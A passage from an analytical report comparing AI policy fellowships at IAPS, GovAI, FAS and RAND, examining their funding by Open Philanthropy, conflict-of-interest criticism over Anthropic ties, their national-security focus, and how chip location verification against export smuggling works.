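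The biggest difference is who chooses the project. GovAI's research fellows spend two weeks exploring the field and then pick their own topic with a supervisor's advice, while IAPS projects usually start from the supervisor's work. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track* lists reports, white papers, journal articles, op-eds and blog posts as possible results. GovAI's applied track is closer to the IAPS model, since GovAI or a partner organisation proposes the projects. According to GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track*, partners in summer 2026 included the UK AI Security Institute. GovAI started this track because the field was short of people for jobs such as operations, communications and program management.

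GovAI also has better data on careers. About 60 percent of its alumni were in longer-term AI governance roles a year after their fellowships, and most of the rest were studying, in temporary jobs or working in other fields. IAPS does not appear to have published a comparable figure. GovAI's alumni also estimated that the fellowship had increased their future impact by around 40 percent. This estimate deserves much less weight, because people can't easily know what they would have achieved otherwise, and those who enjoyed a program may overrate its effect.

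The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a nonprofit that works on science and security policy, offers a much smaller AI safety fellowship. The current one runs from 30 September 2026 to 28 February 2027 and takes an average of five hours a week, according to FAS's *AI Safety Policy Entrepreneurship Fellowship*. Fellows can keep their jobs. They check in as a group twice a month, meet with a mentor monthly, and travel to a retreat in California and a closing event in Washington.

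FAS pays a $5,000 stipend and may give an extra $1,000 to the fellow with the most specific and practical plan. The stipend is small in total, but it works out to $50 an hour for five months at 20 hours a month. Excluding the location payment, an IAPS senior fellow also gets $50 an hour over 12 forty-hour weeks, while an ordinary IAPS fellow gets $37.50.

FAS also expects more of a plan from applicants, who should bring a specific proposal and a credible idea of how the government could adopt it. Each fellow then publishes a policy memo with a strategy for approaching the people who would have to act on it. *Policy Ideas for a Safer AI Future* (Stephenson, Langevin and Gerhardt, 2025) introduces six memos from an earlier round that FAS ran with the Aspen Institute. One proposes a way to assess the risks of using AI in nuclear command systems, and another a grant program to help state and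 local governments deal with AI.

More than 3,700 people applied for the current round, according to FAS's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026). The earlier round had six fellows. If the current round also has six, the acceptance rate is about 0.16 percent, though the cohort may be larger.

| | IAPS | GovAI | FAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 12 weeks full-time, often extended | 12 weeks full-time | Five months, about five hours a week |
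| Location | Washington, London or remote | Washington or London | Mostly remote, with two trips |
| Pay | $18,000–$27,000 | $21,000 in Washington, £12,000 in London | $5,000, with a possible $1,000 award |
| Selectivity | 29 of over 5,600 in 2025 | 74 or 81 of 18,000 in 2025 | Over 3,700 applicants in 2026 |
| Choice of project | Usually within the supervisor's program | The fellow's on the research track, GovAI's or a partner's on the applied track | The fellow's, proposed in the application |
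| Intended product | Publishable research or practical policy work | Report, article or op-ed, or an applied project | Policy memo and a plan to get it adopted |

FAS is the least risky of the three for someone with a secure job and a worked-out proposal. GovAI suits people who have their own research question and can move to London or Washington for the winter. IAPS is a better choice for those who can't relocate, or who know they want to work in AI policy but don't yet know on what.

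## Who pays for the fellowships, and what critics and funders say about it

Both fellowships depend on Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which provided the money that started RAND's program and is the largest known funder of IAPS. Dustin Moskovitz, one of Open Philanthropy's two main donors, was an early investor in the AI company Anthropic. Critics suspect that the people and research he pays for end up serving Anthropic's interests. Open Philanthropy, RAND and Horizon have rejected that charge.

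### How a discretionary gift works

RAND's fellowship began with a discretionary gift, which Matheny, as RAND's head, could allocate without a contract tying it to one study. The gift was $5.5 million, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*.

The same funder dealt with RAND very differently in 2014, when RAND asked for help with a study of marijuana legalisation in Vermont. Good Ventures paid $103,000 for that one report, and it knew the topic, the lead researcher and the deadline before it agreed. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Research for Vermont* explains the grant at length and lists several reservations, including that RAND's rates seemed fairly high. The public notices for the gifts to Matheny are a few sentences each, though the largest of those gifts was about a hundred times the size of the Vermont grant.

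In those notices, Open Philanthropy gives its confidence in Matheny as the main reason. It had been impressed by his work at CSET, in the White House and at IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies.

A discretionary gift makes it harder for a donor to steer a particular report, because the donor does not choose the research question. But the donor still picks the person who chooses it, and later decides whether to give again. Open Philanthropy made six gifts for RAND's technology work in just over two years, so Matheny often had a reason to keep its trust. Outsiders also have trouble tracing these gifts, since nobody can match a given dollar to a given report or fellow.

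### The grants

Most of the figures below come from grant notices published by Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy. The table includes a biosecurity gift because it explains why published totals differ.

| Date | Recipient | Amount | Stated use | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | RAND | $5.5 million | Training program, research fund | Good Ventures |
| May 2023 | RAND | $10 million | Biosecurity | Politico |
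| October 2023 | RAND | $10.5 million | Training program, research fund, graduate school, China research center | Good Ventures |
| January 2024 | IAPS | $2,916,898 | Salaries and operations, including researcher development | Open Philanthropy |
| April 2024 | IAPS | $828,049 | Salaries and operations, including researcher development | Open Philanthropy |
| April 2024 | RAND | $2.5 million | Training program, research fund | Good Ventures |
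| July 2024 (probable) | RAND | $5 million | Emerging technology initiatives | Open Philanthropy |
| August 2024 | RAND | $6 million | TASP | Good Ventures |
| April 2025 | IAPS | $11,510,081 over two years | General support | Good Ventures |
| May 2025 | RAND | $2.5 million | Training program, research fund, graduate school, China research center | Good Ventures |
| September 2025 | RAND | $10 million over three years | Testing AI systems for dangerous capabilities | Longterm Wiki |

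The month of the $5 million gift is an inference. Later notices refer to support in July 2024, and no other known gift fits.

The September 2025 gift was for Canary, a project to develop and run tests of AI systems, not for fellowships. The Audacious Project, which brings donors together to fund large projects, had already raised about $38 million for Canary, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems and is RAND's partner in Canary, expected to receive about $17 million of that.

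Coefficient Giving does not appear to have published a 2026 grant to RAND or IAPS, though funders can take months to list a grant. The lack of a published grant matters more for IAPS, because its two-year grant dates from April 2025 and may run out around April 2027, while the spring cohort is still at work.

Published totals for 2023 differ because they include different gifts. That October, Politico reported a total of more than $15 million, counting the April gift and the biosecurity gift. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, put the total at $16 million in a letter to Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). His footnotes cite the April and October gifts but not the biosecurity gift. The three gifts total $26 million, of which $16 million was for emerging technology.

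The table's total for RAND is close to the total in tax filings. Good Ventures gave RAND $39.3 million in 2023 and 2024, according to Grantable's *The Rand Corporation*, which compiles such filings. The table's RAND gifts for those years total $39.5 million. The filings show nine grants and the table shows six, possibly because Good Ventures paid some in instalments.

### How much of this pays for fellows

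RAND has not published what it spends on the fellowship. Four of the gifts, totaling $21 million, were partly for the training program and partly for other things, so spending on the fellowship could be far below that. It could conceivably be higher, if Matheny also spent part of the two gifts from the summer of 2024 on fellows.

The gifts of April 2023 and April 2024 totaled $8 million and had only two stated uses, training and research. If Matheny split the money evenly, the training half would have covered 40 full-year stipends of $100,000, not counting the cost of mentors, offices or health insurance. Even a small part of the gifts could have supported a sizeable program.

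None of the grants to IAPS mentions its fellowship by name. The 2024 grants mention researcher development, which may include the fellowship. The 2025 grant is for general support, so IAPS can spend it as it chooses. Stipends are probably a modest part of the total. At the published rates, the 28 fellows of 2026 would have received about $490,000 for three months, or 8 or 9 percent of one year's share of the 2025 grant. A full cohort of 45 in spring 2027 would cost between $810,000 and $1.2 million, depending on how many fellows are senior and where they work. Extensions, travel and staff time would add to that.

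Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has supported both organisations on a smaller scale through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund asks evaluators to estimate how much good extra money would do at each applicant, then combines their estimates with Tallinn's judgement of whom to trust. In 2025 the fund recommended $1,022,000 for TASP and $572,000 for IAPS, both as general support, according to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025).

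A matching pledge of $300,000 made up more than half of the IAPS amount, and Tallinn pays it only if other donors also give. Only $22,000 of the RAND amount came with that condition. Some of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommendations never become grants, so the two organisations may not have received these sums. The fund planned to announce its next recommendations in autumn 2026.

### How dependent each organisation is

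RAND as a whole could manage without Coefficient Giving. RAND's *How We're Funded* lists revenue of $469.7 million for the 2025 fiscal year, excluding subcontracts and research RAND initiated itself. Federal agencies supplied about 71 percent of that. The $2.5 million gift of May 2025 was about half a percent of the total, and the $26 million from 2023 equals less than 6 percent of it.

Philanthropy has nevertheless become a substantial source of money for RAND. Contributions and foundation grants came to $91.4 million in 2025, nearly a fifth of revenue. As recently as 2020, *How the RAND Corporation Became One of Philanthropy's Most Important Partners* described a new $400 million fundraising campaign as a huge bet for an organisation that had not previously relied much on donors. RAND says it needs such money to study questions too big, complex or new for its clients to fund. How to govern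 advanced AI was such a question in 2023.

The AI center probably depends on this funder much more than RAND as a whole does. The six technology gifts from April 2023 to May 2025 add up to $32 million, or very roughly $13 million to $15 million a year. If each of the center's 75 or so people cost RAND $200,000 a year, which is only a guess, the staff would cost about $15 million a year. Some of the gifts went to the graduate school and the China center, and the AI center also has clients and other donors. These figures therefore don't show what share of the AI center's budget came from this funder, though losing the funder would clearly hurt the center.

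IAPS looks even more exposed. The three grants in the table total $15.3 million, compared with Tallinn's recommended $572,000. IAPS may have other donors, and it does not appear to publish a budget. Its 2025 grant is worth nearly $5.8 million a year, while its fiscal sponsor, Rethink Priorities, gave its own core budget for 2026 as $7.5 million. If Coefficient Giving did not renew its funding, IAPS might have to cut staff and cohorts quickly.

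Most public criticism has focused on RAND and Horizon, which are better known than IAPS. IAPS deserves at least as much scrutiny for its dependence on funders alone.

### The rules on independence

RAND describes its research as free of commercial, partisan and ideological bias, whoever sponsors it. When Politico asked about Open Philanthropy in 2023, RAND spokesperson Jeffrey Hiday cited "strict guidelines that prevent any funder from influencing our analysis or outcomes". RAND also publishes its financial statements and the names of funders that gave at least $100,000 in a year.

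That list shows that Coefficient Giving recommended an unrestricted gift, which reached RAND through the National Philanthropic Trust, and that Tallinn made a directed one. It does not show how much either gave or what RAND did with the money. Readers have to piece those details together from the donors' websites, as above.

IAPS has a stricter funding policy. It takes no money from for-profit organisations and refuses any funding that it believes might compromise its intellectual independence. Nonprofit funders and individual donors pay for all its work.

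This keeps out direct payments from AI companies, but an individual or foundation that owns shares in an AI company can still give to IAPS. The rule also leaves IAPS to judge which money is compromising, and an organisation that gets most of its known funding from one source is not well placed to judge that source. IAPS answers to the board of Rethink Priorities, which in principle provides an outside check, but it is not clear from the published rules how the board would handle a dispute over a donor.

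### The links to Anthropic

The conflict-of-interest charge is easiest to understand from the ties to Anthropic that existed in autumn 2023. Moskovitz had joined a $124 million investment round in the company in 2021. Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance, was one of Anthropic's four board members. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive and by then its director of AI strategy, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. In September 2023, Matheny joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a five-member body that helps oversee the company.

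In October Open Philanthropy gave RAND another $10.5 million. Muehlhauser, an Anthropic director, recommended the gift, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*. Matheny, an Anthropic trustee, decided how to spend it. RAND was advising Congress and the White House on rules for companies like Anthropic. This can be a problem even if no one acted dishonestly, because people who help run a company can sincerely come to believe that what suits it is good policy.

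RAND's president, Jason Matheny, recommended licensing for advanced AI, both to the House Science Committee and in The Washington Post. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that only a few companies could cope with a licensing system, so it would entrench those that already dominate.

On 19 April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist at RAND, emailed a detailed licensing plan to several members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations set up by the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar. Alstott wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties, that it was "not a RAND report", and that recipients should keep it off the public internet. Hiday confirmed the email to Politico and said the plan was not yet final. Alstott was a permanent researcher, and nothing in Politico's account connects the plan to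 a fellow.

Cruz treated Matheny as a current trustee in September 2024, but the only source in his letter was Anthropic's announcement from a year before. According to Anthropic, Matheny had stepped down in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work. His roles at RAND and on the trust therefore overlapped for about three months. Those months included both the $10.5 million gift and President Biden's executive order on AI, on which RAND had advised.

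Cruz also wrongly called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of Anthropic and OpenAI. Its money came mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna, though it gave OpenAI a $30 million grant in 2017 and had close personal ties to both companies.

### How the funder and RAND replied

Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, told Politico it was misguided to think the organisation, its funders or its grantees were motivated by money. He said Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic, and that the OpenAI grant was for safety work and bought no equity. Hiday said RAND had reviewed Matheny's seat on the trust for possible conflicts and that he was a "financially disinterested trustee".

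These are good answers to the suspicion that Muehlhauser or Matheny stood to get rich, but they don't address divided loyalty. A trustee who earns nothing from a company's success still has duties there and colleagues he respects. Matheny left the trust, and the reason Anthropic gave suggests that he or RAND also came to see the two roles as hard to combine.

Levine also disputed who would gain from regulation, arguing that rules aimed at the most advanced models would impose costs on companies like OpenAI and Anthropic in particular. This would help start-ups and independent researchers, whose less dangerous systems would be exempt. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, thought that any limit on who may work on risky AI would give today's leading companies an advantage.

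Both could be right about different competitors. A rule with a high threshold spares a small company today but makes it more expensive for that company to grow into a rival to Anthropic. Which effect is larger would depend on the threshold and the price of a license, so the general claim that regulation helps incumbents is too simple.

In June 2023 Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark publicly opposed licensing because it looked like picking winners. If RAND was promoting licensing on Anthropic's behalf, it was promoting a policy that one of the company's founders had rejected. Anthropic's interests are closer to the think tanks' work on export controls. In 2025 the company urged the Trump administration to keep restrictions on chip exports, according to the Washington Examiner, and both RAND and IAPS study that subject. But many people with no stake in Anthropic also support those restrictions,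 so agreement on this point is weak evidence of influence.

Moskovitz had personally invested in Anthropic. In 2023 he pledged to put any returns back into his philanthropic work, and said he had invested for the same reason he gave to nonprofits, to address the safety of advanced AI. In 2025 he transferred the stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest.

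The transfer largely addresses the criticism that Moskovitz could profit personally from the policies his grantees recommend. But as long as the charity keeps the shares, it will have more to give, including to AI policy research, when Anthropic does well. A researcher at RAND or IAPS whose recommendation badly hurt the company could, in principle, reduce the money available for future grants. This incentive is remote for any individual and much weaker than owning the shares, but funders and grantees should still disclose it.

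### The ethics objections to Horizon's fellows

In Politico's investigation, two ethics specialists made the best-known objections to fellowships. Both were talking about the fellows that Horizon places in Congress, not the programs at RAND or IAPS.

Tim Stretton, who directed work on congressional oversight at the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued that congressional fellows should not work on issues where their funder has specific policy interests. He said they also should not draft bills or educate lawmakers on subjects where their backers could gain. He saw Horizon's fellowships as the AI industry inserting its own staff into Congress.

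David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, was more concerned that paying fellows through Horizon looked like an attempt to mask their ties to Open Philanthropy, effective altruism or AI companies. He wanted full disclosure, and compared the arrangement to the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC using a seemingly separate foundation to put foreign policy experts in congressional offices.

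Zwetsloot replied that Horizon does not pursue particular policy goals, send fellows to particular offices or screen applicants for their opinions on long-term AI risk. He and Levine pointed out that other groups, including TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science, also pay for technology fellows in Congress. Senator Martin Heinrich's office said its Horizon fellow always worked under senior staff.

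The reply on screening is not quite complete. In an August 2022 document, Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider people "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", among other things. It also said that it valued ideological diversity and did not expect candidates to hold any particular worldview. This falls short of a test of belief, but it might have discouraged applicants who thought such risks were exaggerated.

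Horizon and its funder were also less open about money than Skaggs wanted. Zwetsloot did not answer when Politico asked what share of Horizon's funding came from Open Philanthropy, and Levine would not give a total beyond the first grant of nearly $3 million. Tax filings later showed some of the funding. Good Ventures gave Horizon $11.8 million in general support in 2023, according to Grantable.

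Stretton's objection is much weaker when applied to research fellows. Fellows at RAND or IAPS normally work under the think tank's name, so an official who reads their report can discount it, whereas a fellow in a senator's office may help write the bill. Skaggs's point about disclosure applies better to research fellows, because a reader who sees RAND's name on a report will not necessarily think of Moskovitz.

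Horizon and RAND have ties beyond the fellows Horizon has placed there. Matheny was on Horizon's board when Cruz wrote to him in September 2024. Cruz asked RAND to identify everyone whom another organisation had paid for work at RAND since January 2021. A full answer would show how many people at RAND had an outside sponsor.

### What would show that a donor changed the findings

The most direct evidence of donor influence would be an email in which a donor asked for a change, along with drafts from before and after. A grant agreement that let the donor approve reports would also be damaging, as would a finished study that RAND or IAPS withheld after a donor complained. Former fellows and reviewers could describe such pressure even without documents.

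None of this appears in Politico's investigation, Cruz's letter or the Washington Examiner's 2026 report on CSET and the Biden White House, and none seems to have emerged elsewhere about RAND or IAPS. Cruz invited whistleblowers to contact his office in his letter. The Washington Examiner cautioned that ties to a think tank do not mean its donors dictated anyone's opinions, since donors often support people who already agree with them.

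The lack of evidence is mildly reassuring, but outsiders can't see RAND's drafts and internal reviews. Discretionary gifts also leave less evidence to find, because a donor who never discusses a particular study has no reason to write emails about it.

Alstott's email fits the Examiner's explanation better than the claim that funders bought the research's conclusions. He was circulating a detailed licensing plan in the same month that Open Philanthropy made its first technology gift to RAND, so he had probably formed his opinion before the money could have influenced it. A wider test would compare what researchers wrote before and after they received the funding, or what RAND recommended on the same question when Open Philanthropy paid and when a government client paid. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

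Donors can have a large effect on research without changing any of its findings. Open Philanthropy's money launched RAND's training program, and its grants to IAPS have paid for much of the staff who choose and supervise fellows. People who don't share its concerns about advanced AI have had to look elsewhere for the salaries, mentors and time to write that those who do have received. Measuring that effect would require knowing which applicants and project proposals the two organisations rejected, and neither appears to publish this.

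## Why the fellowships lean towards national security

Most of the research subjects listed by RAND and IAPS concern security. RAND lists eight research areas for its AI center. Four are about preventing or surviving attacks and disasters: AI security, the misuse of AI in biology, resilience to biological disasters, and mirror life. Compute is on the list partly because governments might use control over computing power as a policy tool. No area is specifically about jobs, discrimination or privacy, though "technology policy and governance" is broad enough to include them.

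For its spring 2027 fellowship, IAPS names as key fields chip export controls, AI-enabled cyberattacks and technology for verifying that countries or companies use computing power as agreed. The research IAPS highlighted for 2025 has a similar slant, with five of the seven items concerning cybersecurity, data center security, government capacity for AI-driven national security crises, chip smuggling or China. The other two are a guide to governing AI agents and a framework for keeping the reasoning of AI models open to inspection.

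### Backgrounds and projects at IAPS

The fellows are more varied. Eleven of the 28 people on IAPS's 2026 list had a security background. This count includes anyone whose profile lists work for the armed forces or a defence or intelligence body, or work described there as national or international security. It excludes Calvin Duff, the British diplomat, who reported on national security trials in Hong Kong but did not work in security.

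Six of the ten senior fellows meet this test, but only five of the 18 ordinary fellows do. Kevin Cutright, for example, is a retired Army officer who taught philosophy at West Point. Experienced people who want to move into AI policy seem to come disproportionately from security jobs, so this slant may grow if IAPS recruits more senior people.

IAPS features four of its 2026 mentors, one each in national security, verification, international governance and compute policy. Verification and compute policy, like national security, deal largely with what rival countries might do. IAPS chose which mentors to advertise, so these four may not be typical.

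Fellows' projects indicate a fellowship's focus better than their backgrounds do. Of the 27 profiles of 2025 fellows that IAPS published, 19 describe work done during the fellowship. Twelve of those 19 fellows had at least one project on military AI, export controls, cyberattacks, the security of AI models or companies, or relations between rival powers. Whether the last category counts as national security is debatable, and without it the number falls to eight or nine. For example, Yohan Mathew worked on a report about AI agents that can carry out cyber operations with little human help, and Natasha Karner compared how the UK and NATO adopt AI for defence.

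However, a fellow's background does not determine what they work on. Yvette Bourcicot, the former Army official, spent part of the 2026 fellowship helping to implement state AI safety laws with The Future Society.

### Where the lean comes from

RAND began as a military research project. The US Army Air Forces created it in 1946, under a contract with Douglas Aircraft, to keep the civilian scientists who had helped win the Second World War. According to RAND's *Our History*, its first task was to design a satellite within three weeks. It became an independent nonprofit in 1948. During the Cold War, its researchers helped the Air Force make sure its bombers could survive a surprise Soviet attack and strike back.

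RAND still runs three research centers for the Defense Department and one for the Department of Homeland Security, and federal agencies supply most of its revenue.

RAND had also used fellowships to train security specialists, so an AI fellowship focused on security fitted its experience. RAND's *Stanton Nuclear Security Fellows Program* describes its aim as developing "the next generation of thought leaders on nuclear security issues". RAND's national security division similarly aims to develop strategists and policy leaders, according to RAND's *About NSRD*.

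Despite this history, RAND could have run a fellowship on a topic other than security, such as AI and work. Its researchers also ran the largest health policy study in US history, which enrolled 2,750 families in experimental insurance plans, and they spent a decade studying housing vouchers. Donors, rather than defence clients, pay for much of the AI center's research.

The donors' priorities explain more. Open Philanthropy had long focused on threats that future AI might pose to human survival, as Politico reported in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Its April 2023 gift to RAND was for research on "potential risks from advanced AI".

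Fear of catastrophe differs from concern for national security. Mirror life, for instance, might endanger people, animals and plants everywhere, whichever country created it. But the two concerns overlap because many of the feared catastrophes involve a weapon, a theft or a hostile state, and governments already have departments for those. Someone who worries that AI could help terrorists make a pathogen can brief counterterrorism officials, but it is less obvious whom to brief about the risk that AI might one day escape human control.

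The evidence that donors caused the lean towards national security is circumstantial. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, said in 2023 that the organization also funded many AI policy groups that did not particularly share its concerns about catastrophe. So it could have funded a broader program if RAND or IAPS had wanted one.

Both organisations also had a political reason to choose security. Republicans and Democrats have repeatedly sponsored bills together on AI chips and China. Representative John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House's China committee, backed one in June 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar's bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips* (2026). IAPS describes its fellows as "responding to priority policy windows", and a fellow with twelve weeks has good reason to pick a subject Congress might act on soon.

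The White House's interest has been less dependable. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, described a shift in White House policy towards protecting American chip companies' market share. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace warned in the same article that location checks make sense only if the US government cares about restricting China's access to chips, and that it might not care for much longer. Fellows who choose a topic because it is politically popular risk the government losing interest before they finish.

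Clearance rules affect who can do the research. RAND's rule effectively limited its US fellowship to citizens, so a German labour lawyer living in Washington could not have joined. The rule probably also attracted people who wanted careers in classified work and put off some who did not.

Being eligible for a clearance does not oblige a fellow to study security. The eligibility rule seems to be more a result of RAND's focus on security than a cause of it, although it may reinforce that focus by narrowing the range of people who propose projects.

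Comparing RAND with IAPS helps to separate these causes. IAPS has no defence history or clearance rule, and its fellows come from many countries, yet it works on much the same topics. It shares RAND's main technology donor and Washington audience. The donor and the politics therefore probably matter more than RAND's past or the clearance rule. Two organisations are a very small sample, though, and they also share people, such as Mauricio Baker, who works at RAND and mentors for IAPS.

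### How a chip location check works

Chip export controls are a good example of the topics fellows take on, because the work needs both technical and policy knowledge. Developers train and run the most capable AI models on specialised chips, which only a handful of companies design and make. The US government restricts sales of the best chips to China to slow the development of advanced AI there, including for military use. The rules are fairly easy to apply to a direct sale but much harder to enforce once a chip has left the country.

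Smugglers usually work through a third country. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at IAPS, told Transformer that a shell company or distributor in a place like Malaysia imports the chips legally, relabels them and ships them to China. The shell company then disappears. Shipments range from a handful of chips to as many as 10,000. A Financial Times investigation found that about $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips reached China in three months in 2025, though Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said that year that there was no evidence of diversion.

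The Bureau of Industry and Security has few staff to enforce the controls and no reliable way of knowing where a chip is after it is sold. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, from September 2026, describes the smuggling as large enough to undermine the controls. People who want to keep the controls are therefore drawn to location verification, a technical check on which country a chip is in. It would give officials a list of suspicious chips to investigate, instead of making them follow paperwork through several countries.

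GPS works badly for verifying where AI chips are. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that satellite signals often can't get through the walls of a data center. GPS is also easy to fake, with equipment that costs as little as $200, according to IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*. IAPS instead recommends measuring how long a chip takes to answer a message.

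If a company in Kuala Lumpur buys chips and promises to keep them there, a trusted server in the city can check by sending a chip a message and timing the round trip. The chip uses a secret cryptographic key in its reply to prove its identity. A signal covers about 200 kilometres of optical fibre in a millisecond, so the chip can be at most 100 kilometres away for each millisecond the round trip takes. A reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,000 kilometres. A reply from Shenzhen, roughly 2,500 kilometres away, would take at least 25 milliseconds.

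The method is hard to cheat because an owner can't make a signal travel faster than light. The owner can delay a reply, but that makes the chip look further away, which is the opposite of what a smuggler wants. A slow reply gives officials a reason to ask questions, though it doesn't prove smuggling, since the network may be congested.

This method locates a chip only to within about 10 to 1,000 kilometres, depending on the technique and the network. That is often enough, because officials only need to know that the chip isn't in China. The check is harder near China's border, where a chip inside the country may respond almost as quickly as one outside it.

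A determined smuggler with a private fibre line that carries signals faster than expected can fool a location check that relies on typical internet speeds rather than the physical limit. More fundamentally, Wayne Tee and Jonathan Happel warn that someone with physical access to a chip might extract its secret key, so that a computer in Malaysia could answer on behalf of a chip in China. Their paper, *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, proposes identifying each chip by measurable quirks of its hardware instead, and they re-identified up to 100 percent of chips in small tests. Even a perfect location check would not reveal who is using a chip over the internet.

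IAPS estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. It later estimated, according to Transformer, that the system would need 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Using existing cloud servers, as a demonstration on Nvidia's H100 chips did, might reduce this. Even the highest figure is small compared with the $1 billion of chips smuggled in three months, so cost is not a strong objection.

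Feasibility and trust are more contentious. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements in one bill "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who cosponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment on his account.

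Nvidia has also built software that works out which country a chip is in from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers, as The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* reported. This supports Foster's account, at least for honest customers, but the software is optional and a smuggler would not install it.

The trust objection is stronger. If foreign buyers believe that American chips are being used to spy on them, some may turn to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei, and the United States would lose sales and influence. IAPS replies that the method lets owners prove roughly where their chips are without exposing their data. Engineers may find this more convincing than foreign governments do.

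### The dispute over catastrophe and present harms

The best-known criticism of this orientation came in October 2023, when Deborah Raji told Politico that the concern with speculative harms was "almost like a caricature of the reality that we're experiencing". She feared it would distract lawmakers from what AI systems were already doing, such as introducing bias, spreading misinformation and weakening privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had helped write the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, called the focus on cataclysmic risk "speculative science fiction". He wanted to know how likely the feared events were and what evidence supported them.

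RAND's spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, replied that analysts can and should discuss catastrophic risks while they consider AI's other effects. Venkatasubramanian was worried about Congress, which he thought had so little patience for technology that "we get one shot". Both could be right, because a large research organisation can study two subjects at once more easily than Congress can legislate on both.

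Civil rights groups tried to compete for that attention. In September 2023 the American Civil Liberties Union, Public Citizen and others held a briefing on Capitol Hill, which Senator Cory Booker attended. Raji thought Open Philanthropy's network had far more money and was much better organised.

Part of the criticism is now outdated. Protecting AI models and defending against AI-enabled attacks have become ordinary government work, so it would be wrong to call them science fiction. In 2025 IAPS analysed the implications of a reported cyber campaign that AI had carried out largely by itself, and Ben Carroll, one of the 2026 fellows, works on national security policy at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The likelihood that AI will cause human extinction is still much more uncertain, and Venkatasubramanian's questions about evidence still apply to it.

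His prediction about Congress also looks too pessimistic. In November 2026 lawmakers were considering three chip-security bills for the annual defence bill, so they had not stopped paying attention after one attempt. But the crowding-out argument was about discrimination and privacy, and these bills don't show that Congress has had time for those subjects as well.

The charge of crowding out other subjects is weaker against fellowships than against Congress. Donors who worry about catastrophe probably would not have spent the same money on fellows studying biased hiring software, so the fellowships may have added security researchers without taking many away from other subjects. They do take up some of officials', journalists' and talented applicants' time, and nobody seems to have measured how much.

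### What a security focus leaves out

People who study AI mainly as a security problem tend to ask what an adversary could do with it. That question is a poor starting point for deciding who should support workers who lose their jobs, or what a person can do after software wrongly rejects a benefits claim, because neither case involves an adversary. None of the 19 project descriptions from the 2025 fellows is mainly about workers, discrimination or privacy.

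The closest is probably a paper by Oliver Ritchie, a former British civil servant, on what advanced AI could mean for government finances. Several 2026 fellows had relevant experience. Ethan Chiu's thesis examined the chip industry's migrant workers, drawing on visits to eight centres of the industry. David Veldran had worked on AI and the workforce at the American Enterprise Institute, and Michael Endrias was a law student specialising partly in privacy. Their IAPS profiles do not list what they worked on as fellows.

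IAPS has done more on European rules and international governance, mostly by placing fellows at The Future Society. In the 2024 cohort, according to IAPS, Amin Oueslati led The Future Society's contribution to the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, working on how to assess and reduce risks. Jonathan Schmidt analysed drafts of the code, especially what developers must monitor after releasing a model. Tereza Zoumpalova ran a public consultation that brought civil society groups into preparations for the Paris AI summit. A year later, Su Zeynep Cizem helped launch a call at the United Nations General Assembly for international limits on unacceptable uses of AI.

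Security specialists can also take up other topics. Baker, who researches how to verify AI agreements, has also proposed a project on tracking AI's effects on jobs, for instance through large, regular surveys. The proposal appears in MATS's *Mauricio Baker*, a page for prospective trainees, so it was not an IAPS project. Other fellowships have a broader focus from the start. Mila (2025), an AI research institute in Montreal, set up its policy fellowship to connect AI research with other disciplines.

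An applicant could still propose to study labour or civil rights at IAPS, but would probably need an outside supervisor or an unusually strong independent project. Someone mainly interested in discrimination may do better at an organisation where several colleagues already work on it.

The lack of foreign perspectives is a practical problem even for security research. Location checks on chips would mostly affect companies and officials outside the United States, and would work better with their cooperation. A Malaysian customs officer might know far more than a Washington analyst about how chips go missing.

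## What fellows produce

IAPS names a published document for only three of the twelve fellows in its 2024 cohort. The other nine did research with no named publication, analysed draft European rules or ran a public consultation. Work also varied in the 2025 cohort. According to IAPS, Niel Swanepoel built an interactive dashboard of the supply chain for advanced AI, and Craig Jolley helped develop a proposal for the United States and China to notify each other of serious AI incidents.

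### Reports, comments, briefings and meetings

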